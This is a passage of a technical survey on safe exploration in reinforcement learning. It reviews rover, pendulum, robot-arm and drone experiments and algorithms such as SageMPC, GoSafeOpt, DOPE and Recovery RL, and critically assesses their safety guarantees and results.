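Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on random grids where each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could go down any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares around it. It explored a larger share of the grid than agents without a safety constraint, on grids from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares. They did 1,000 runs for the smallest size and 20 for the largest.

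The second test simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, divided into 50 × 100 squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. On 20-metre squares, it could go down 20 metres in one move but up only 1.75 metres, so it could not directly reverse many moves.

The rover started with a rough height map based on satellite data. It could measure heights from a distance, but less precisely at greater distances, and it earned a larger bonus for observing squares whose height was uncertain. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of its height map (a measure of its total uncertainty) and how long it took to plan each step.

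| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| p = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| p = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Average environment, p = 0.98 | About as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Even under the strictest constraint that still allowed exploration, the rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained rover, because the unconstrained rover spent most of the run stuck in a crater. Among the constrained rovers, a lower p gave access to more ground and led to more learning. At p = 1 the rover could not explore at all, because its height estimates always left some chance that it would be unable to return.

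The results do not establish that p = 0.70 is the best setting, because the paper reports only one result for each setting, on one map, and does not report how often the rover became unable to return. A rover that accepts more risk can learn a great deal if it is lucky and almost nothing if it gets trapped early. The finding that some constraint is better than none is more reliable, because the repeated grid tests also support it.

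The third counterexample matters in practice. When the constraint used the average environment, the rover explored as poorly as it did with no constraint, even though p was nominally 0.98.

With the safety constraint, planning took about three to seven times as long. At p = 0.98, planning all 15,000 steps would take about 24 hours, compared with 7 hours without the constraint. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, the Mars Science Laboratory rover covers only about 20 metres in 16.6 minutes at top speed, so even 11 seconds of planning per square would hardly delay it. Such pauses would be too long for a faster robot, and a larger map would lengthen them.

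Neither experiment tests the full method. In both, the outcome of a move is certain once the heights are known, so they test the average over beliefs but not the average over random outcomes such as skids. The agent also knows exactly which differences in height it can cross. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) identifies only one earlier approach for unknown random transitions, Moldovan and Abbeel's, but notes that this approach requires the agent to already know how to calculate transition probabilities from the visible features of a state.

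### Certain return when moves are unknown but not random

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the agent knows what its actions do, but requires that the same action in the same state always have the same result and that the agent observe this result without noise. A state is safe if the agent can return from it to the safe seed S_0 with certainty, so the method needs neither a safety function g nor a failure probability δ.

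The method assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Let K_s be the most that the result can change per unit of distance between states, and K_a the most it can change per unit of difference between actions. If the agent has seen action a′ in state s′ lead to s″, then the result of action a in state s lies within a distance of

K_s · d(s, s′) + K_a · d(a, a′)

from s″. Each observed move gives one such range, and the true result must lie in all of them. The agent certifies a state if some action there has only results that are already in the safe set. It repeats this until it can add no more states.

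In one of their simulations, a robot jumps along a line with increasingly deep mud on both sides. The ground is dry between −3 and 3, which is the safe seed, and the robot cannot move at all beyond −9 or 9. Suppose the robot has jumped by −2 from position 3 and landed at 1. Since K_s is 3, the same jump from 3.2 must land within 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of position 1, between 0.4 and 1.6. (The true landing point is about 1.27.) That range is all dry ground, so the robot can certify position 3.2 before going there.

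To choose its next experiment, the agent estimates how much trying each safe but uncertain action would narrow the possible results of all actions. It divides this by the number of moves needed to reach and try the action. This rule enlarged the safe set more efficiently than choosing safe actions at random or aiming for the largest immediate expansion.

In a second simulation, on hilly ground, the agent that aimed for immediate expansion certified positions as far as −6.2 on one side. It then stayed near that edge and never got past 1.7 on the other side. No method certified the whole safe range within 600 actions.

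The certainty depends on K_s and K_a being high enough, just as SafeMDP's certificates depend on L. The slope in the hilly simulation steepens without limit, so no single K_s holds everywhere. Bıyık and colleagues used one that holds around the central region. Both simulations had one dimension. In higher dimensions, the agent has to explore the whole boundary of the safe set, which contains exponentially more states. The method also cannot handle skids, because a single random result would violate the assumption behind every range.

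### Certain return when moves are random but known

Shinde and colleagues make the opposite assumption. Their agent knows the probability of each result of every action but not the safety function g. They require the agent to return with probability 1 as long as the intervals for g are correct, so they can still use a safe region.

To allow for slips on the way home, Shinde and colleagues start with all the states that pass the pessimistic test and remove the unsuitable ones:

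1. The program keeps the states from which the agent has some chance of getting back to the old region using only actions that cannot take it outside the certified states.
2. It repeats the test, now requiring that no action be able to take the agent outside the states it kept.
3. It stops when a round removes nothing.

Suppose the agent's only way back from a cell C works 90% of the time and otherwise drops it into D, a certified cell with no exit. The first round removes D but keeps C, because the agent may return from C and cannot land in an uncertified cell. The second round removes C, because its way back can now lead outside the remaining states. Under Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, an agent could still use C at p = 0.90.

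From every state that remains, the agent has some chance of getting home within a limited number of moves, and no slip can take it out of the set. It can therefore keep trying until it returns, which happens with probability one but may take a long time. To enter a new state, the agent must also use an action whose possible results all lie in this set.

The method was tested in 80 simulated runs across eight maps with hazards such as craters. The robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise went diagonally to one side or the other. The method was compared with a version of GoOSE modified to check the safety of its next intended state before moving.

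| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the safety limit | Average number of states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinde and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |
| Modified GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 564 |

This is strong evidence that ignoring slips is dangerous when they are so common. It is less informative about how the method compares with others that allow for randomness, because the discrete test included no other such methods. Zero violations in 80 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%.

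Requiring a guaranteed return works here because each move has only three possible results, all nearby. If every move away from the seed had even a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent breakdown, no new state would qualify and the robot could never leave the seed. Moldovan and Abbeel made p adjustable because they expect most real systems to have some small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks them. Shinde and colleagues also have a version for continuous states, but it drops the return guarantee, so a robot using it can get stuck.

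## Continuous states and unknown dynamics

On a grid, an agent can stop in any square, and a program can find every way back by marking squares one at a time. Most real machines can't stop in every state, and they have too many states to mark individually. Six numbers can describe a simple drone's state. Even if each had only 50 possible values, there would be about 16 billion states, and in reality each number varies continuously.

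Momentum adds another difficulty, because whether a car's state is safe depends on its speed as well as its position. If a car's brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A car heading for a ditch eight metres away at that speed is still on safe ground but can no longer stop in time.

The agent may also have to learn its own dynamics, the equations that give the next state for each state and action. Small errors in the learned equations compound as the agent predicts further ahead. If each step adds an error of up to 0.01 and existing errors grow by 10% per step, the prediction can be off by 1.6 after 30 steps.

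Methods for such systems replace the path back with a control plan. The plan must respect the safety limit throughout and end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this set could be all parked positions on certified ground, where keeping the brakes on is enough to stay safe.

### Regions of attraction and predictive control

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, certified a region of attraction, a set of states from which a controller brings the system back to a resting point, such as a pendulum balanced upright. They used a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If the function decreases at every step from all states where its value is below some level, the system never leaves that set of states and eventually settles at the resting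 point.

The agent learned the dynamics with a Gaussian process and certified a level only if the function decreased under every plausible version of the dynamics. Measurements inside the region reduced the uncertainty, so the agent could certify a higher level and therefore a larger region.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, extended a 2018 conference paper that used model predictive control instead. In this technique, an agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Here, the agent also computes a region containing every plausible state of the system for each planned step, and the last region must lie inside the terminal safe set. If the agent cannot find a new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one. It therefore always has a way back to the safe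 set, but this alone does not ensure that it learns everything it safely could.

### SageMPC: known dynamics and unknown hazards

SageMPC, by Prajapat and colleagues, combines predictive control with a guarantee of full exploration. The agent's dynamics are known exactly, but it has to learn the safety function g from noisy measurements. For example, a car with known steering dynamics may have to learn where the obstacles are.

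The pessimistic set S_n^- again contains the states with l_n(s) ≥ h, and the optimistic set S_n^+, which now includes a tolerance, those with u_n(s) − ε ≥ h. The number of measurements is n here, because t now stands for time. For any set S and terminal safe set Z, the method defines

R_T(Z, S) is the set of all states on a path that obeys the dynamics, starts in Z, stays in S and ends in Z after time T.

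This single definition replaces the reach and return operators used on grids. R_T(Z_n, S_n^-) is the pessimistic region and R_T(Z_n, S_n^+) is the optimistic one. The program uses an optimiser to find just one path that meets the conditions, so it never computes either region in full and needs no grid.

The basic algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The optimiser looks for a path in the pessimistic region that passes through a state whose interval is at least ε wide.
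2. The agent goes to the start of the path, follows it to that state and takes a measurement.
3. It updates the intervals and follows the rest of the path back to Z_n.
4. The run ends when no such path exists.

The terminal safe set Z_n must lie inside S_n^- and never shrink. A known controller must be able to keep the system inside Z_n, and the agent must be able to get from any state in Z_n to any other through certified states within time T_c.

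SafeMDP always measures at the expander with the widest interval. Here, a robot can measure at any state whose interval is at least ε wide, so it doesn't have to cross the whole region to reach a state with a slightly wider interval.

### A limit that does not depend on the number of states

SafeMDP's theorem allows more measurements the more states there are, so it would allow infinitely many in a continuous space. The new proof avoids this by adding up the squared widths of the intervals at the measured states. Each is at least ε², so after n measurements the total is at least nε². The information gain limits the same total to C β_n Γ_n, with the same C as in SafeMDP's theorem. Therefore

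n ≤ C β_n Γ_n / ε².

With the values from the earlier 1,000-state example, the limit is 1,733 measurements for the entire run, compared with 1.7 million under SafeMDP's theorem. The new limit on the run's duration is n(T + T_c), because each measurement takes at most one trip inside Z_n and one path of length T.

The limit is finite only if β_n Γ_n grows more slowly than n. Prajapat and colleagues say this holds for common kernels that are smooth enough. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d dimensions, the best known bounds on Γ_n guarantee this slower growth only if d is less than 2ν. The popular setting ν = 5/2 therefore meets this condition in up to four dimensions.

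### What full coverage means for a moving system

The paper's coverage theorem says that, when the run ends,

R_T(Z, S^ε) ⊆ R_T(Z, S_n^+) ⊆ R_T(Z, S_n^-) ⊆ R_T(Z, S),

with probability at least 1 − δ. S is the set of truly safe states, and S^ε is the set of states that are safe by a margin of at least ε. As with GoOSE, the optimistic region ends up inside the pessimistic one.

The proof only has to consider the boundary. Suppose an optimistic path left the pessimistic region. Where it crossed the boundary, the lower bound would equal h, and the upper bound would be at least h + ε because the path is optimistic. The interval there would be at least ε wide, so the agent would still have had something to measure and the run would not have ended.

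This argument assumes that the agent can reach the boundary of the pessimistic set and still return. Prajapat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pendulum that can rotate only counter-clockwise, towards a hidden obstacle. To learn where the obstacle is, the agent would have to move the pendulum close to it, but by then the pendulum could not turn back. The method keeps the pendulum safe but cannot guarantee full exploration.

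The paper shows that cars, wheeled robots and drones meet the assumption, but the proof requires unlimited control inputs, and real brakes are limited. A car going just slowly enough to stop before an obstacle is at the boundary of the returnable states, although its position may be well inside the certified area. The paper suggests handling input limits by making the input part of the state, but it doesn't work out the details. The gap probably matters little for hazards that depend only on position, since the car can approach the same place more slowly.

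What counts as full coverage also depends on T. If Z contains only the starting point and T is one second, full coverage includes only the states the agent can visit and return from within a second. A terminal set that grows with the certified area largely removes this restriction, because the car then only has to stop rather than return to its starting point.

### Replanning and the simulations

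The basic algorithm wastes time by returning to Z_n after every measurement. SageMPC instead looks for a path from the agent's current position through another informative state to Z_n. If it finds none, the agent can follow the rest of its old path back to Z_n.

SageMPC can also work toward a goal. It takes the best resting point in the optimistic region as its target and measures as close to that target as the pessimistic region allows. It stops once the best point in the pessimistic region is at least as good as the target.

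Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that steers like a unicycle, with four runs in each of ten random environments. SageMPC explored the whole safely reachable area without a safety violation, as did the basic algorithm and a version of SageMPC that also used a Lipschitz constant. SageMPC was faster than the basic algorithm, and the Lipschitz constant made it faster still.

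A simulated car then had to reach goals among unknown obstacles. It planned curved paths around them, and when one goal turned out to be unsafe, it settled at the best safe point instead. The longest calculation took 259 milliseconds, after 146 measurements. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 2.6 metres in that time, so it would need to start calculating before it reached the measurement point.

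As in the grid experiments, the intervals were narrower than the theorem requires. They extended 1.73 standard deviations each way, which gives a borderline state a 4.2% chance of being unsafe. The hazard maps were also random draws from the kind of Gaussian process that the agent used as its model. The simulations are good evidence that the planning works, but they don't show what happens when the kernel is wrong.

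### SageDynX: sets of policies in place of sets of states

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, study the reverse case. The agent knows which states and actions the limits allow, but has to learn how its actions affect its state:

s(k+1) = f*(s(k), a(k)) + η(k).

Here f* is the unknown dynamics, k is the time step, and η(k) is noise with a known bound. A Gaussian process gives an interval for each component of the next state. F_n is the set of all dynamics that fit these intervals after n updates. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains f* throughout the run.

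When the dynamics are unknown, the agent cannot tell exactly which states a policy will lead to, so it certifies policies instead of states. A policy works under given dynamics f if, whatever the noise, it keeps the system within its limits for H steps and leaves it in the terminal safe set.

| Set of policies | Dynamics under which the policy must work | Margin from every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Every f in F_n | None |
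| Truly safe, with tolerance | f* | ε |
| Optimistic | At least one f in F_n | ε |

Suppose a car on an icy road approaches a wall at 6 m/s, and its brakes slow it by an unknown amount between 3 and 5 m/s every second. It needs between 3.6 and 6 metres to stop. Braking 7 metres from the wall is safe even under pessimistic assumptions about the brakes, while braking at 5 metres is safe only under optimistic ones. If the car brakes at 7 metres and finds that it slows by at least 4.5 m/s every second, it needs at most 4 metres to stop, so braking at 5 metres is now safe under pessimistic assumptions too.

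### Learning from a plan that goes wrong

SageMPC can drive exactly to the state it plans to measure, but an agent with unknown dynamics may miss its target. In each round, such an agent therefore looks for a pessimistic policy that would reach a sufficiently uncertain state under at least one plausible version of the dynamics. If the agent reaches that state, it gets the information it planned to collect. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been inaccurate along the way, and the measurements from the trip correct the model.

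This argument requires two tolerances. The agent plans to reach a state where the model's uncertainty is at least ε_d, and the proof guarantees at least one measurement where it is at least ε_c, with

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η̄) Σ_{i=0}^{H_c−1} (L_f + L_w)^i.

L_f is the most that the predicted next state can change per unit of distance, and L_w is the same limit for the model's uncertainty. η̄ is the noise bound, and H_c is the length of the plan, including time to move around inside the terminal safe set.

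The sum can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For L_f = 1, L_w = 0.1, η̄ = 0.001 and H_c = 31, an ε_c of 0.01 gives an ε_d of 0.21. The limit on the number of updates grows with 1/ε_c², so it is about 440 times what it would be if ε_c could be as large as ε_d. The final tolerance ε also cannot be much smaller than the noise, because more data do not make the noise predictable.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system always stays within its limits and that exploration ends after a limited number of updates. By then, the agent can also certify every policy that is truly safe with margin ε and connected to its known policies, though it may first need to make a short move inside the terminal safe set. Two policies are connected if the agent can gradually change one into the other while every policy in between is also safe.

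The terminal safe set has to meet stricter conditions than before, because its controller must work under all dynamics in F_n. The intervals require a known norm bound for each component of the dynamics, so the earlier dispute about whether anyone can know such a bound applies here too.

### Learning only enough to do the task

Learning the dynamics everywhere would be wasteful, so SageDynX learns only as much as it needs for a high reward:

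1. It finds the highest reward possible under any plausible dynamics, using an optimistic policy.
2. It finds the pessimistic policy with the highest guaranteed reward.
3. If the difference is small enough, it stops exploring and uses that pessimistic policy.
4. Otherwise, it follows a pessimistic policy towards an uncertain state relevant to the task, updates the model and plans again from there.

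The resulting policy is within a constant multiple of ε of the best connected safe policy over the next H steps. The guarantee assumes the agent already knows its dynamics accurately inside the terminal safe set, and does not cover rewards beyond H steps.

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a minimum number of measurements that any algorithm needs. For the squared exponential kernel, they say their algorithm matches this minimum up to logarithmic factors. In a six-dimensional system with ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the logarithmic factor is about 98 in the minimum and 91 million in the upper bound for their algorithm. The match therefore does little to help estimate how long learning will take.

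### How SageDynX performed

In simulation, a drone had to trace a heart shape and a car had to follow a racing track. Each test compared SageDynX with an agent that did no further learning and one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards. In both tests, with ten random seeds each, SageDynX broke no limits, and its total tracking error relative to an agent with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of that of either comparison agent. Planning for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half of the 60-millisecond time step.

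The two-stage agent used its first 500 steps with the drone and its first 1,000 with the car to learn dynamics that it may not have needed.

The safety results are weaker evidence. The program could not check every dynamics in F_n, so it checked 15 random samples. If the true dynamics were like a sixteenth sample, they would have a 1 in 16 chance of being worse than all 15 at any given point in the plan. An additional safety margin can make up for this, but the researchers left it out and instead chose enough samples to stay safe in practice. For the drone and the car, the agent also knew the general form of the equations and had to learn only the coefficients.

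SageMPC and SageDynX each solve a problem that the other does not address. A rover on unfamiliar ground faces both problems, because the locations of hazards and the grip of its wheels are both unknown.

### Safe settings separated by unsafe ones

SageDynX covers only connected policies, and SafeOpt cannot cross a wide band of unsafe options. If a robot controller is safe at gains of 1 to 2 and 4 to 5 but shakes the machine dangerously at gains between 2 and 4, an algorithm that starts at 1.5 will never try 4.5.

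A trial of a robot controller lasts for some time, so a computer can watch it and switch to a different controller if it starts to go wrong, whereas SafeOpt cannot take back a film recommendation halfway through. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this switching to test controller settings outside the certified set. The method can move between separate groups of safe settings, but it would not help a robot travel between separate places, such as a rover trying to reach a plain on the far side of a canyon.

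GoSafe learns which settings are safe from which starting states, in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the certified settings.
2. It tries certified settings from other starting states to learn where each one could serve as a backup.
3. It tests an uncertified setting. If the machine reaches the edge of the states for which it has a backup, the backup takes over.

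If a trial finishes without triggering the backup, the setting is safe and becomes a new starting point from which SafeOpt can expand. If the backup takes over, GoSafe puts the setting aside and reconsiders it when more backups are available. The interruption shows only that the machine was leaving familiar states, so the setting may still be safe.

### GoSafeOpt: backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe needs a grid over the machine's states, which is impractical beyond about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by collecting backups during ordinary trials. If a setting is safe for a whole trial, it is also safe from every state the machine passes through, because what happens next depends only on the current state. The setting can therefore serve as a tested backup for each of those states.

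Let G(x, s) be the lowest value of g during a run with setting x from state s, and let l_n(x) be the lower bound on it from the normal starting state. GoSafeOpt lets a risky trial continue from state s only if it knows a backup setting x_b, tested at a visited state s_b, for which

l_n(x_b) − L_G (d(s, s_b) + Ξ) ≥ h.

L_G is the most that G can change per unit of distance between starting states, and Ξ is the furthest the machine can move before the next check. The check applies SafeOpt's pessimistic test to states during a trial instead of to settings before it.

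Suppose safety is a robot arm's distance from a wall, with h = 0, L_G = 2 and Ξ = 0.01 metres, and the backup is certified to keep the arm at least 0.10 metres from the wall. The arm may then move up to 0.04 metres from the visited state. If the next check finds that it has moved further, it is at most 0.05 metres from that state, and the backup still keeps it from hitting the wall, since 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.

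### What the backup relies on

Under its assumptions, GoSafeOpt adds no risk. The theorem keeps all trials safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including those that test uncertified settings. The assumptions are more demanding than SafeOpt's, however:

- The agent must measure the machine's full state often enough and know Ξ.
- Safety must depend on the worst moment of a trial. With a limit on total cost, the risky setting and the backup could each stay within the limit but exceed it together.
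- The designer must know L_G.

L_G is probably the hardest to justify. A controller might recover a pendulum from any tilt below 20 degrees and let it fall from any tilt above that. Close to 20 degrees, a tiny change in the starting state can determine whether the pendulum falls, so over an unlimited time no finite L_G is large enough.

An error may also do more harm than in SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its model certifies as safe. GoSafeOpt deliberately runs a controller that may drive the arm into a wall, and it depends on the backup to stop the arm. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find suitable ranges for their settings before tuning the real arm.

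If the best controller takes the machine through unfamiliar states, the backup interrupts every trial of that controller, so the algorithm never measures how well it performs. GoSafe may learn more backups than GoSafeOpt because it deliberately explores starting states, while GoSafeOpt gets backups only from its ordinary trials. Both methods require the machine to return to its starting state for each new trial, which is easy for a robot arm but difficult for a rover.

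### Results with GoSafe and GoSafeOpt

The researchers compared both methods with SafeOpt or a version of it. In two of the tests, they also used expected improvement with constraints, a standard method that avoids settings likely to fail but does not rule them out.

| Test | Method | Unsafe trials | Unsafe trials with expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Furuta pendulum | GoSafe | 0 | 10 and 7 in two runs |
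| Simulated arm reaching a position, 20 runs | GoSafeOpt | 0.1% | – |
| Simulated arm following a path, 20 runs | GoSafeOpt | 0 | Over 15 on average |
| Real arm following a path near a wall, 3 runs | GoSafeOpt | 0 | – |

On the pendulum, GoSafe found a second group of safe settings, but the best of them was only slightly better than SafeOpt's. GoSafe also needed 100 extra trials to learn backups before it could search outside the certified set. Expected improvement found a similar controller within 28 trials. It was faster partly because a model setting encouraged faster exploration, so the difference in trials is not due to safety requirements alone.

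The advantage was much larger when the simulated arm had to reach a position. SafeOpt could hardly improve on its starting controller, while GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best result from a grid search. The 0.1% of trials that were unsafe amounts to about four out of 4,000. All of them occurred while the algorithm was testing certified settings, not while it was testing risky ones with a backup in place. Ordinary SafeOpt could therefore have failed the same way had it started in the other group of safe settings.

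On the real arm, GoSafeOpt chose stiffer control along the path than the manufacturer's default, and the arm followed its path more accurately. There were no violations in 150 trials, which is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

### A known policy as the backup

A backup can also come from outside the learning process. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent has a cautious policy from the beginning and learns a model of the dynamics while it tries other policies. When the model's predictions become too uncertain, the agent switches to the cautious policy. This can interrupt even a safe policy, because the agent does not yet know enough to recognise it as safe.

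The analysis assumes that, from any state, the cautious policy has an expected total cost no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong assumption for unfamiliar states, where the cautious policy may be untested, and the paper separately considers what happens when the assumption fails. The limit also applies to expected total cost, so it permits some violations that SageMPC and GoSafeOpt are designed to prevent.

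## Methods that tolerate some violations: average-cost limits and learned recovery policies

Under a limit on average safety, the agent may use a policy π if its expected total cost stays within a budget τ:

E_π [ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ τ,

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, the sum runs over the steps of one episode, a run of fixed length, and E_π is the average over everything that chance could do in that episode.

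### What an average allows

Suppose the cost is the number of minutes a rover's drive motor overheats. The budget is an average of 10 minutes per run, and the motor burns out after 15. A policy takes a short cut over ground that is equally likely to be firm or soft. The motor stays cool on firm ground, but on soft ground it overheats for 20 minutes and burns out. The average is (0 + 20) / 2 = 10 minutes, so the policy is within budget. Another policy that overheats the motor for 11 minutes in every run is over budget, although it never burns it out.

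The designer can avoid this by assigning a cost of 1 to a burnt-out motor and 0 to everything else, then limiting the average cost to 0.001. This caps the probability of burning out the motor at 0.001. For fuel or money, where two moderate losses are about as bad as one large one, an ordinary average is sensible.

A low-cost step can also offset a high-cost one within a single run. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by applying the limit to the mean cost of each step separately. (A CMDP is a constrained Markov decision process.) Its algorithm may still exceed the limit while exploring, but the paper bounds the sum of these excesses.

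### Optimism and pessimism about policies

An agent that starts without knowing the costs or transition probabilities can keep to such a budget if it is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, apply this to whole policies instead of states. Their algorithm OptPess-LP adjusts its estimates r̂ and ĉ as follows:

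optimistic reward = r̂(s, a) + m · w(s, a)

pessimistic cost = ĉ(s, a) + (1 + H|S|) · w(s, a), with w(s, a) = √(Z / N(s, a)).

N is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at that step of the episode, H is the number of steps per episode, |S| is the number of states, and Z is a logarithmic term. The factor H|S| accounts for possible errors in the agent's estimate of the probability of each next state, since each error could affect the cost of all the remaining steps. The multiplier m is even larger, so that the agent still tries actions that the pessimistic costs discourage.

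The algorithm also needs a policy π_0 that is known to be safe, with an expected cost c_0 below τ. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It calculates the pessimistic expected cost of π_0. If this is at least halfway from c_0 to τ, the agent uses π_0 again and gathers more data.
2. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose pessimistic expected cost is at most τ.
3. It uses linear programming to find the one with the highest optimistic reward.

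With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent uses has a true expected cost of at most τ. As in SafeMDP, δ accounts for errors in the estimates. But τ limits only the average cost, so an episode can exceed it even if every estimate is right.

With the same probability, the total regret over K episodes is at most about

(H³ / (τ − c_0)) · √(|S|³ |A| K),

ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, where |A| is the number of actions. Four times as many episodes only double this total, so the average loss per episode halves. Earlier algorithms achieved similar regret, but their total violation could grow at the same rate.

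The bound gets worse as c_0 approaches τ, because the agent then has less room to experiment. The proof compares the agent with one that tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the best policy and π_0. If these policies have pessimistic costs of 26 and 2, the coin-tossing agent can follow the best policy a third of the time and stay within a budget of 10.

The penalties are so large that the algorithm may never try a policy other than π_0. In an invented problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the penalty would be 1.07 per step even if the agent had tried the same action in the same situation in all million episodes. The true cost of a step is at most 1. Over 20 steps, the pessimistic cost of π_0 is therefore above 21. The budget cannot exceed 20, so the agent would use π_0 in every episode.

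### When the agent knows no safe policy

If the agent does not know a safe policy, Liu and colleagues no longer guarantee zero violations. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only the expected cost c_0 of some safe policy. It penalizes cost and increases the penalty weight whenever the estimated cost plus a safety margin exceeds the budget. The margin shrinks as the agent learns. With high probability, the total violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes.

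That constant can be enormous. In the same invented problem, with τ = 10 and c_0 = 2, the margin takes about 41 billion episodes to shrink to 4, half the gap between τ and c_0. The bound on total violation is roughly proportional to that number of episodes. Costs can also cancel out between episodes, because an episode whose policy is under budget offsets one whose policy is over it.

### DOPE: more optimism, the same caution

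Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept using the known safe policy for very long periods. Their algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, keeps the reward bonus and the penalty on cost, and also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data.

Favourable transition probabilities could make a dangerous policy appear to have a low expected cost. But the penalty on cost is large enough to cover the difference between these probabilities and the true ones, so the true expected cost stays within budget.

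DOPE also needs a known safe policy, and it uses only that policy at first. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy it uses is within budget, so a designer who wants 95% confidence must set δ to 0.01. Its regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|S|, which is 10 for a problem with 100 states.

In one test, a wireless base station streamed media to a device with a buffer of up to 20 packets. The station had to keep the buffer from emptying while using its fast service for at most 5 of the 10 steps in an episode, on average. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP used a policy that exceeded this limit. A third algorithm, which was also optimistic about cost, went far over it. DOPE's regret began to level off during the test, while OptPess-LP's kept growing linearly.

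The right amount of optimism also depends on how long the agent will run. In experiments in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, too small an exploration bonus kept the agent from enlarging its safe region, and too large a bonus made it explore too much and lose reward. This loss mattered less in longer runs. With more pessimism, the agent kept to its limit more reliably but explored less.

### Certifying two target numbers

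DOPE and OptPess-LP keep separate estimates for every state, action and step, which is impossible for a robot with continuous states. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues avoid this problem in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), searches over only two numbers, a target reward and a target safety cost. It first trains a neural network on recorded episodes. Given the two targets, the network chooses actions like those in recorded episodes with similar totals.

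The robot often misses these targets. In one simulated task, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, a network whose target cost was equal to the limit incurred 2.23 times that cost. PLS therefore treats each pair of targets, z, the way SafeOpt treats an option with an unknown score. It starts with low targets known to be safe, runs the robot for 20 episodes per pair, and models the average reward and cost with two Gaussian processes. High cost is bad, so the upper bound determines what the robot may try. A certified pair z certifies another pair z′ if

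u_t(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ τ.

As in SNO-MDP, the agent first enlarges the certified set and then looks for the highest reward inside it.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total safety cost of an episode under the chosen targets is at most τ for every pair the agent tries during the whole search. It does not limit the cost of any single episode, and it does not cover data collection.

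It also assumes that the relation between targets and actual costs behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process. Wachi and colleagues prove that this is approximately true when transitions are nearly deterministic and the data set is large, apart from a small bias that the confidence intervals do not account for.

The experiments use L = 0. With that value, the formula as written would certify every pair as soon as one passed, so the program presumably checks each pair's own interval, as the SafeMDP experiments did.

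PLS was tested on nine simulated locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 20. It was the only one of seven methods whose average cost was within the limit on every task, and its highest average was 90% of the limit. On seven tasks, it also earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. The same kind of network with fixed targets exceeded the limit on two tasks and was sometimes too cautious on others. On the hopping robot task, for instance, it earned a normalised reward of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for PLS.

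PLS tried a few unsafe targets during its search, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to the probabilistic guarantee and the difficulty of building an accurate model. They also point out that near-optimal targets do not ensure a near-optimal policy, since the network may be unable to produce one.

### Recovery RL: a second policy takes over

A robot can also try to escape trouble when it gets close to it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one policy for the task and a second, the recovery policy, to get away from danger. A neural network called a safety critic decides which of them acts. It estimates the risk Q of each action from the equation

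Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the robot is violating the constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

Because of the discount factor γ_risk, Q is usually lower than the probability of a violation. With γ_risk = 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen in eight steps has a Q of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. At a threshold of 0.2, the recovery policy would take over only seven steps before the crash, which may not be early enough.

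Small risks can also add up without Q ever reaching the threshold. If every step carries a 1% chance of a violation, Q is always about 0.05, so the recovery policy never takes over. Yet a violation within 100 steps is more likely than not.

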